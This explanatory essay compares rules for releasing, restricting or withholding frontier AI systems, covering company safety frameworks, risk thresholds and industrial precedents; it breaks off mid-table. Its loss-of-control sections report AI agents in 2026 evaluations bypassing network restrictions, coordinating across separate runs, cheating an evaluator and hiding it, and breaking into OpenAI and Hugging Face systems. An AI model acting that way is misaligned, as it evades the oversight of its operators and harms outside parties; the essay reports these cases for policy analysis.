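# How to decide whether to release, restrict or withhold an AI system that poses several serious risks

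## The choice to release, restrict or withhold an AI system

A release decision determines who may use a new AI system and on what terms. The developer usually makes it, sometimes within limits that a government has set. Most of the systems at issue are general-purpose models, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. People use the same model to write software, answer medical questions or, when it runs as an "agent", carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. This range of uses makes the decision difficult because, for example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them.

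Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that much of the danger from the most capable systems could come from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release the finished model. Risk managers call these "go/no-go decisions". The name is a little misleading, because a developer has several choices in between.

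### From no training to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale. Both scales start from a finished model, but developers can also decide earlier not to train the model at all. They also have to treat internal deployment (using a system inside the company that built it) as an option with its own dangers.

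| Option | Who can use the system | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Nobody | Nothing needs taking back; the developer can still train the model later |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and its own automated processes | All use of the system, unless someone has stolen a copy |
| Vetted users | People or organisations that the developer has checked | One user's access, or everyone's |
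| Public service with some functions blocked | Anyone, except for requests that the service refuses | Access; the developer can also tighten the blocks for all users at once |
| Full public service | Anyone, through the developer's servers | Access |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing, once other people hold copies |

A developer can restrict access by vetting users, blocking functions, or both. Toby Shevlane calls the general approach "structured access", according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). People reach the model only through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can enforce its policies, watch for abuse and revoke permission. The developer can also widen access in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes starting with a few selected customers, while the developer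 can still update or shut down every running copy with little disruption, and adding more people as confidence grows.

When a developer instead releases a model's weights, which are the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. Websites that host the files can delete them, which puts off casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. Open weights also let a university or a small company study a model it could never afford to build, adapt it to a neglected language, or keep sensitive data on its own computers.

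Revoking access to an AI system does not undo harm already done with it. If an attacker has used a publicly available AI service to break into a hospital's network, closing the attacker's account the next day leaves the network compromised.

"Withholding" a system usually means keeping it inside the company, where it may still be used heavily. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first within the firms that develop them. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers already rely on highly capable models for engineering and AI research, and insiders could misuse these models without outside oversight. Companies often fix a public product's faults when they become visible, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no equivalent external check on a system that only employees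 see.

The other weakness of keeping a model in-house is that its weights can be stolen. A thief would get roughly what an open release would have provided, except that the model would be more capable and the thief would have no reputation to protect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

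### Misuse, discrimination and loss of control

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm. A criminal gang might use a model to find a weakness in a company's software and write code to exploit it. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The gravest cases concern biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

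A system discriminates when it treats people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability, whether by design or in effect. Suppose a large employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down anyone with a long gap in their work history. Many of those people were ill, so disabled applicants lose interviews, and most never learn why, even though neither the developer nor the employer intended this.

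*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists "correlated" bias and discrimination among the factors that can make harm severe or even catastrophic, alongside weapons misuse and loss of control. Discrimination is easy to leave out of decisions about the most powerful models because one lost interview is a small harm compared with an epidemic. But if hundreds of employers rely on the same model, an applicant it marks down at one firm will be marked down at the next. The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias in its 2025 edition but left it out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

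Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The nearest real example involved AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that the agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

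People stopped the agents, so the incident falls short of the severe scenarios Bengio and colleagues describe, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In their February 2026 report, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that three conditions occurred together outside the laboratory that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe scenario either.

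It is easiest to identify who causes the harm in misuse, where a person with bad intentions uses a tool the developer supplied. Discrimination usually arises without bad intent, from patterns in a model's outputs and the reliance that employers, banks or officials place on them. In loss of control, the system itself takes the harmful steps, though some dispute that description. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary corporate liability. The two sides are closer than that title suggests, since in its own press release the panel gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. A company can still be answerable for a break-in that a model directly caused.

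The more severe a harm is, the less often it tends to occur. A biased ranking tool can do a modest harm thousands of times a day. Misuse ranges from routine fraud to a biological attack that might never happen but could kill enormous numbers of people. The record of loss of control is short and consists of contained incidents. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Experts disagree sharply about whether loss of control could lead to human extinction, which some consider plausible and others dismiss.

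The risks differ in how far their harm can be repaired. An employer can correct a ranking tool and compensate the applicants it can identify, though not always for the years they lost. Nobody can recall stolen data or reverse a death. Severe loss of control is irreversible almost by definition, which is a large part of why some people would treat it differently from the other risks.

### What a decision rule has to settle

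A complete rule for release has five parts: a trigger, a standard of comparison, a way of combining several risks, a response to doubt, and someone with the authority to decide.

The trigger is usually a threshold. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary. One example would be the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a stated level or probability of harm that counts as too high. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

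AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds because testers can check what a model is able to do far more easily than they can estimate how many people it will hurt. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief, calls these thresholds a compromise for that reason. Capability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest deriving capability thresholds from risk. The developer or regulator first states how much risk is acceptable, then maps the ways a model could lead to harm, and uses that map to work out the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit unless safeguards were in place. Koessler and colleagues want a company to fix whichever threshold it uses in advance, because a company with a finished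 product has strong reasons to find its risks acceptable.

The comparison can use residual, absolute or marginal risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, so refusals, monitoring and user checks count towards meeting a limit on it. Absolute risk is the risk from a system regardless of what other systems make possible, while marginal risk is only the risk it adds to theirs. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, a new model might have a high absolute risk but a marginal risk close to zero.

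Even if a regulator limits the marginal risk of each model, the increases can add up. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and a regulator lets each new model raise it by up to 0.2 percentage points over the systems already available. If ten successive models each add 0.15 points, all ten pass, but together they raise the chance of disaster to 2.5%. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which could include a company's own earlier models, be limited to its competitors' models, or assume no AI at all. Koessler and colleagues see a particular danger in counting models that competitors have yet to release, because each company could then justify recklessness by saying that the others will be reckless too.

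When an AI system poses several serious risks, it is hard to decide how to combine them. American rocket-launch regulation shows that the method can change the decision. Regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure), then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and a risk of 10 in a million for each of the other hazards would fail under the old rule and pass under the new one.

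Release rules are most often vague about what to do when the evidence is uncertain. A developer can make two mistakes, withholding a safe system or releasing a dangerous one, and it has to decide which is worse whatever threshold it uses. The American standards body NIST, in advice that Barrett and colleagues adopt, recommends stopping development and deployment when the risk is unacceptable, until the developer can manage it. This gives less guidance when tests are inconclusive than when the danger is known. One response is to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

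Today the developer often decides, so a private company sets the level of danger for people who never agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds. They also describe arrangements less strict than a ban, in which crossing a threshold requires the company to run deeper tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who might then hold a veto.

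### Four rules, and when they apply

Four rival rules specify these parts differently. Under the separate-limits rule, a developer releases a system only if every listed risk is under its own limit. Under the summed-harm rule, the developer releases the system only if total expected harm is under one limit. Total expected harm is the probability of each harmful event times its size, added up over all events. Under the net-benefit rule, the developer chooses the option whose benefits most exceed its harms. Under the proof-first rule, the developer withholds the system until they have shown that it is safe.

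These risks can arise before a public launch. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in primarily to a research model that the company used only internally, so a rule that took effect at release would have come too late. Some laws already apply before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of the legal texts it examined. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also call for reports to regulators on internal use.

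Less evidence is available, though, when a rule applies earlier. Before training, nobody can test the model, and the amount of computing power the training will take is one of the few things a regulator can measure or forecast. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to identify models for extra duties. Koessler and colleagues accept such a threshold as a first filter but reject it as grounds for a go/no-go decision, because computing power predicts a model's abilities only roughly and its harm even more roughly.

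## The view that each risk should have its own limit

Under the separate-limits rule, any one serious risk can stop a release. The developer lists the risks that matter, numbers them from 1 to n and sets a limit, T, for each. It then estimates the residual risk, R, of each under the planned release. The developer may release the system only if

R<sub>i</sub> ≤ T<sub>i</sub> for every risk i.

Under this view, the developer divides each risk by its limit, and the largest result must not exceed 1. Suppose a model's biological risk is at 20% of its limit, its loss-of-control risk at 50% and its cyber risk at 110%. The release fails because of the cyber risk, and halving the biological risk would not change that. The developer must reduce the cyber risk or choose a narrower form of access. The risks depend on who gets the system, so a model that fails as an open-weights release might pass for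 vetted users. If several options pass, the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own risks and thresholds, and most of the safety frameworks that followed set a separate threshold for each risk.

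### The case for separate limits

A limit is most useful if the company publishes it before the test results arrive. Engineers then know what they have to build, and outsiders can later check whether the company stayed within it. Separate limits also leave less to argue about once the results are in than a single total does, because the company can dispute how much each risk should count toward a total.

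Separate limits also reduce the evidence needed to stop a release. A safety team that finds one clear breach does not have to show that it outweighs everything else about the model. Nobody has to measure an epidemic, a power cut and an AI system that nobody can switch off in a common unit. The dispute over whether loss of control could end in extinction affects only the limit for loss of control, whereas under a single total it would affect the verdict on every model.

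A company that can trade one risk against another will reduce whichever is least expensive to reduce. Blocking questions about dangerous pathogens loses an AI company few customers, but blocking security work annoys the software engineers who pay for much of its service. Separate limits also prevent the company from using good results on biological risk to excuse a looser policy on cyberattacks, as it could if the two risks shared one limit.

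A drawback of this rule is that false alarms become more likely as the list of risks grows. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has about a 23% chance of failing at least one. Someone who favours separate limits can argue that this is acceptable because a company can usually reverse a wrongful delay, but adding a risk to the list still makes the whole rule stricter, whether or not anyone intended that.

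### How OpenAI applies the rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To become a "tracked category", a capability must also create a plausible, measurable risk that did not exist with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories qualify, and each has two thresholds.

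| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production of a biological threat through connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
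| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new route with no precedent. At High, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the model in all three categories. For biological and cyber capabilities, it also requires safeguards against misuse before any external release. For cyber capabilities, it must also have safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its operators did not intend, before using the system internally on a large scale, because a model that can break into computers might also get around the company's own restrictions. At Critical,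 OpenAI undertakes to halt further development in every category until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff then send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or a review by outside experts.

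If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. They identify the ways severe harm could occur, match each with safeguards, and assess the remaining risk. For misuse, they might argue that users cannot extract the dangerous capability, that monitoring will catch abusers in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes different conditions.

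The group has no veto. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The board of directors can reverse a decision.

Unlike the formal rule, this procedure has no stated T. OpenAI describes the capability levels in some detail, but it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the residual risk, and it gives no probability or quantity that would count as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, judges the 2025 text clearly better than its predecessor but objects that the sections on safeguards leave out the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right, because outsiders can read in advance which capabilities will trigger the procedure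 but not how much risk the people applying it will accept.

The 2025 text is version 2, and OpenAI has been revising it since the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company would extend the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its training practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards in research, internal use and public release. Version 3 does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

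OpenAI's second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to meet the company's duties under Californian and European law and comes closer to the formal rule. It says that OpenAI does not deploy a model without further mitigation if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't put a number on "acceptable" either. It also says that OpenAI has in some cases treated a model as having reached a new threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

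### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework set levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. When a model reaches one of the misuse levels, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. The levels refer to harm more directly than OpenAI's do. For example, a model reaches the cyber level when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

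Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its rules, starts from catastrophic outcomes in three areas (chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control). Meta then works out scenarios that could produce them, with separate scenarios for skilled and unskilled attackers. If tests indicate that a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, Meta will develop or deploy it only after putting safeguards in place and validating them. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model a risk level before mitigation, and this level determines the security measures it needs. Once the safeguards are in place, staff assess the residual risk, and one of these two executives can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more mitigation.

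xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has given actual numbers. Its risk management framework of August 2025 covers misuse and loss of control. For misuse, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like weapons of mass destruction. For loss of control, its dishonesty rate must stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else.

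Anyone with the test questions could check these figures, and a company could not decide afterwards what "sufficiently" meant. But the figures don't measure risk. Suppose a model answers just under 5% of restricted queries and an attacker words the same query twenty different ways. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker would get at least one answer about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, but the example shows that a low answer rate need not mean a low chance of harm. The other limit is harder to justify, because a model that lied in 49% of the pressured cases would pass, and no argument connects that rate to any particular chance of losing control of the system.

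### The same model under different cyber limits

All four companies limit cyber risk in some form, but they draw the line in different places and measure different things.

| Developer | The cyber line | What settles whether a model has crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Ability, tested with refusals largely removed |
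| OpenAI, Critical | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or invents and executes new attacks, with little or no human guidance | Ability, tested in the same way |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Ability, plus a judgement about attackers, victims and damage |
| Meta | Contributes substantially to a scenario that could end in a catastrophic cyber outcome | Ability, compared with what the scenario needs |
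| xAI (2025) | Answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries | Behaviour, with refusals in place |

A hypothetical model can break into the network of an ordinary mid-sized company without human help, but usually fails when the target has installed every update and uses strong login checks. With its safeguards on, it answers 3 in 100 restricted queries. OpenAI would probably classify this model as High, because an ordinary company's network is arguably "reasonably hardened", and would then have to write a Safeguards Report before releasing it. The model would not count as Critical.

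Meta might reach the opposite result. The first version of its framework, from February 2025, listed among its catastrophic outcomes the automated compromise of a corporate network protected to best-practice standards, which the imagined model fails to achieve. Under the newer wording, the result would depend on whether partial success amounts to a substantial contribution. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many criminals would use the model and how much damage they would do, and two competent analysts could easily disagree. At xAI, the model would pass at 3%.

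Part of this disagreement is less serious than it looks, because both companies might release the model with similar refusals. OpenAI's High level triggers a requirement for safeguards, while xAI's figure already includes their effect. However, OpenAI would also have had to protect the model against theft and examine what the model might do inside the company. A good answer rate provides no evidence about either of these risks.

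The documents of a single company can differ too. The upper two cyber tiers in OpenAI's legal framework closely follow the High and Critical levels in its *Preparedness Framework*. Yet the legal framework defines a severe incident as one with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. If OpenAI had calculated its capability levels from the harm it was willing to risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, such different definitions should have produced different levels. It seems more likely that experts set the levels by judgement and that the definitions of harm had little influence on them.

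### How precisely companies define tolerable risk

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, quantified this vagueness in December 2025. They scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published since the Seoul summit on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

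Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%, so the low scores were not simply the result of asking for things no company does. Every provider scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

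These grades cover only what companies have published. A company could keep strict limits that it does not publish, or publish excellent ones and ignore them, and different assessors might weight the criteria differently. But published documents matter a lot for the separate-limits rule, because its greatest advantage is that everyone can know the limits in advance. A framework that identifies worrying abilities but does not specify how much risk is tolerable provides perhaps half of that advantage.

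### Objections to separate limits

A system can stay within every limit and still be too dangerous overall. Suppose the limit for each of three catastrophes is a 1% chance, and a model has a 0.9% chance of causing each. It passes, but its chance of causing at least one of them is about 2.7%. Ten such categories would allow a combined chance close to 10%. The total allowed also depends on how the developer divides risks into categories. If "misuse" has a limit of 1%, splitting it into biological and cyber misuse with 1% each doubles the allowed risk, even though the actual risk is the same.

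The natural reply is to choose the total first. If society will tolerate a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, each of the three limits can be 0.5%, and any system that passes will stay within the total. But a model with risks of 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.1% would then fail with a total of 0.9%, while a model with three risks of 0.5% would pass with a total of 1.5%. Someone who cares only about the total will find this perverse. The approach also requires limits that are numbers on a shared scale. OpenAI's High thresholds for biology and cyber are not, so nobody can check whether the risks they allow add up to something tolerable.

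The risks are also not independent. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber abilities that can also act for long periods without direction might get past the company's monitoring and restrictions, which would make every other risk harder to track. A biological risk that is below its limit while monitoring works may be above it once a model has disabled the monitoring. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category. Anyone using separate limits carefully would go further and estimate each risk assuming that the safeguards might fail together.

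Recent evidence supports the charge that companies rewrite limits when they reach them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release, with strengthened protections, on 3 September, before any new version of the framework had appeared.

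This is not clearly a loosening, because the 2025 text required a halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and it let the company write that standard. In August OpenAI also added requirements for closer isolation of the computers on which models run code, and for monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. There is also good reason to revise old limits, and having them in writing at least makes the revisions visible. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and its writers had to imagine what a Critical model would be like.

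Still, the people who revise the limits also want to release the model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework and the leadership approves them, just as with a release. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in some circumstances after a rival has released a dangerous system. A company could reduce the problem by applying each new version only to models whose training has not begun, or by letting an outsider veto changes. If it does neither, its limits are better understood as current policy than as promises.

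The last difficulty is that risks left off the list have, in effect, no limit. OpenAI, for example, tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework and set a Critical level for it. It dropped persuasion from the second version, saying that the risk did not fit the new definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a response from society at large. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that no response from society could deal with persuasion at the old Critical level. Mowshowitz argues that the purpose of such a framework is "tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems". Google DeepMind did set a level for manipulation. OpenAI has since included the risk in its legal framework, but it calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers. Neither OpenAI nor Meta sets a limit for discrimination in these frameworks.

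OpenAI makes a risk a tracked category only if it can be measured, so the risks that testers understand least are the most likely to be left out. In 2025, OpenAI listed the ability to act for long periods without direction and the tendency to undermine safeguards as "research categories", which it studies without giving them High and Critical levels. Both are close to what went wrong in the break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

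Some companies search for risks missing from their lists. Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, designs tests for any they find, and keeps a separate set of outcomes that need more research before it can set thresholds. This gets risks onto the list sooner but cannot guarantee that the list is complete. A limit on total harm would have the same gap, since nobody can add up harms they have not thought of. The fault specific to separate limits is that a company can weaken the rule it faces by removing a risk from its list, without making any system safer.

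## The view that expected harms should be added up against one limit

The summed-harm rule replaces the separate limits with one limit, L, on total expected harm. If p is the yearly probability of a harmful event and h is the size of the harm, the developer may release the system only if

p<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub> ≤ L.

Suppose L is 100 expected deaths a year. A model has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that kills 3,000 people, which contributes 60 expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that kills 30,000, which contributes 30. The total is 90, so the model passes. If it also had a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills 2,000, the total would be 110 and the model would fail, even though this third risk adds the fewest expected deaths.

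### The case for a single total

The public bears all of a system's risks at once, so a limit on the total covers the whole risk people face. A single limit also removes the advantage a company can gain under separate limits by splitting one risk into several, because the total stays the same.

Expected harms can be added even when the risks are connected. If a computer break-in makes a biological attack more likely, the sum is still correct as long as the estimate for the biological attack includes the extra probability. The developer has to avoid counting the same loss twice, for example once under password theft and again under the ransomware attack that followed from it.

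Koessler and colleagues stress the advantage of a common unit. If a company measures cyber and biological risk in expected deaths or dollars, it can set both limits at the same level and spend its safety budget consistently. A company that picks capability thresholds by judgement could accept, say, ten times as much harm from one risk as from the other without knowing it. They concede that the estimates would bring this benefit even without a fixed limit.

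A common unit also helps a developer compare ways of releasing the same model. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm and notes that this changes with deployment conditions. A developer can therefore calculate a separate total for open weights, a public service and access limited to vetted users, and see which totals fall below L.

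Even so, Koessler and colleagues would for now use estimates of expected harm only to help set capability thresholds and as one consideration among several in release decisions. Their main reason is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. They would give the estimates more weight if they became more reliable.

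### Limits in nuclear and industrial safety

Regulators who worry about large accidents often use a graph called an F/N curve. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a line across the graph, and a plant's curve has to stay below it. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. A steeper line gives extra weight to large accidents.

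For chemical sites, British regulators have used a limit of one accident in 5,000 years that could harm 50 or more people. About 50 of the country's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded it when the regulator estimated the risks around them. Official guidance extends this point into a line on which doubling the deaths halves the allowed frequency. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear industry has a steeper line, on which the allowed frequency falls faster as deaths rise.

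| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency, British chemical sites | Highest frequency, Dutch nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a billion years |

Multiplying deaths by frequency gives 0.01 expected deaths a year in every row of the British column. In the Dutch column the product falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, so the Dutch line is stricter than a limit on expected deaths would be.

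Countries and industries disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite an acceptable yearly frequency of one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, and one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator that wanted to base L on existing limits would find that these two differ by a factor of 100,000.

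British law also requires operators to keep reducing risks that are already within the limit. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Above an upper threshold, an operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, and below a lower one good practice is normally enough. Between the two, it must adopt every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

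*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, put numbers on this duty for chemical sites. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Suppose a new valve would prevent 0.1 expected deaths over the life of a plant, a benefit of £165,000. If the plant's risk is already low, the operator might have to pay up to about that much for the valve. Near the intolerable limit, it might have to pay ten times as much, because the guidance suggests 10 as an upper value for the ratio of cost to benefit. An AI developer with the same duty could not stop reducing risk once its total fell below L. It would also have to add any monitoring that cost little relative to the harm it prevented.

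The closest precedent for the summed-harm rule is the American rocket-launch limit that replaced three separate ones. Regulators express it in expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or injure. The US Air Force had adopted the same combined limit in 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the older limits, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016). The agency also kept a cap for individuals, under which no single hazard from an expendable rocket may give any member of the public more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty.

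### A calculation for cyberattacks

AI companies have no record of 5,000 launches to consult, but cybercrime is common enough for a rough calculation. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempted one in July in order to express the companies' differently worded thresholds in a single unit. For each type of attack, they calculate

yearly harm = N × P × h,

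where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the loss from each success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the differences for ten types of attack, and multiply by an exposure factor for the form of release. A public service has a factor of 1. Open weights have a factor of 2, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

The subtraction follows *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which sets out nine attack scenarios, estimates the risk in each without AI, and then estimates how much risk AI adds if every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it.

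Anterola and colleagues put cybercrime damage in a world without AI at $500 billion a year. They take this estimate from another research group, which combined surveys of victims in Britain and the United States with figures on security spending. The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

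They divide the $500 billion among the ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock files and demand payment, their figures are 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and a loss of $4 million per success, or $100 billion in all. They then suppose that the public can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assume this adds 10%, or 5,000, to the number of ransomware attempts, and that 60% of the added attempts succeed. They chose 60% because Mythos Preview completed a simulated break-in to a corporate network in six of ten test runs. The extra harm from ransomware is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten types of attack, the extra harm is $67.9 billion a year.

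| Form of access | Extra harm per year | If the baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion | Under $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion | No |
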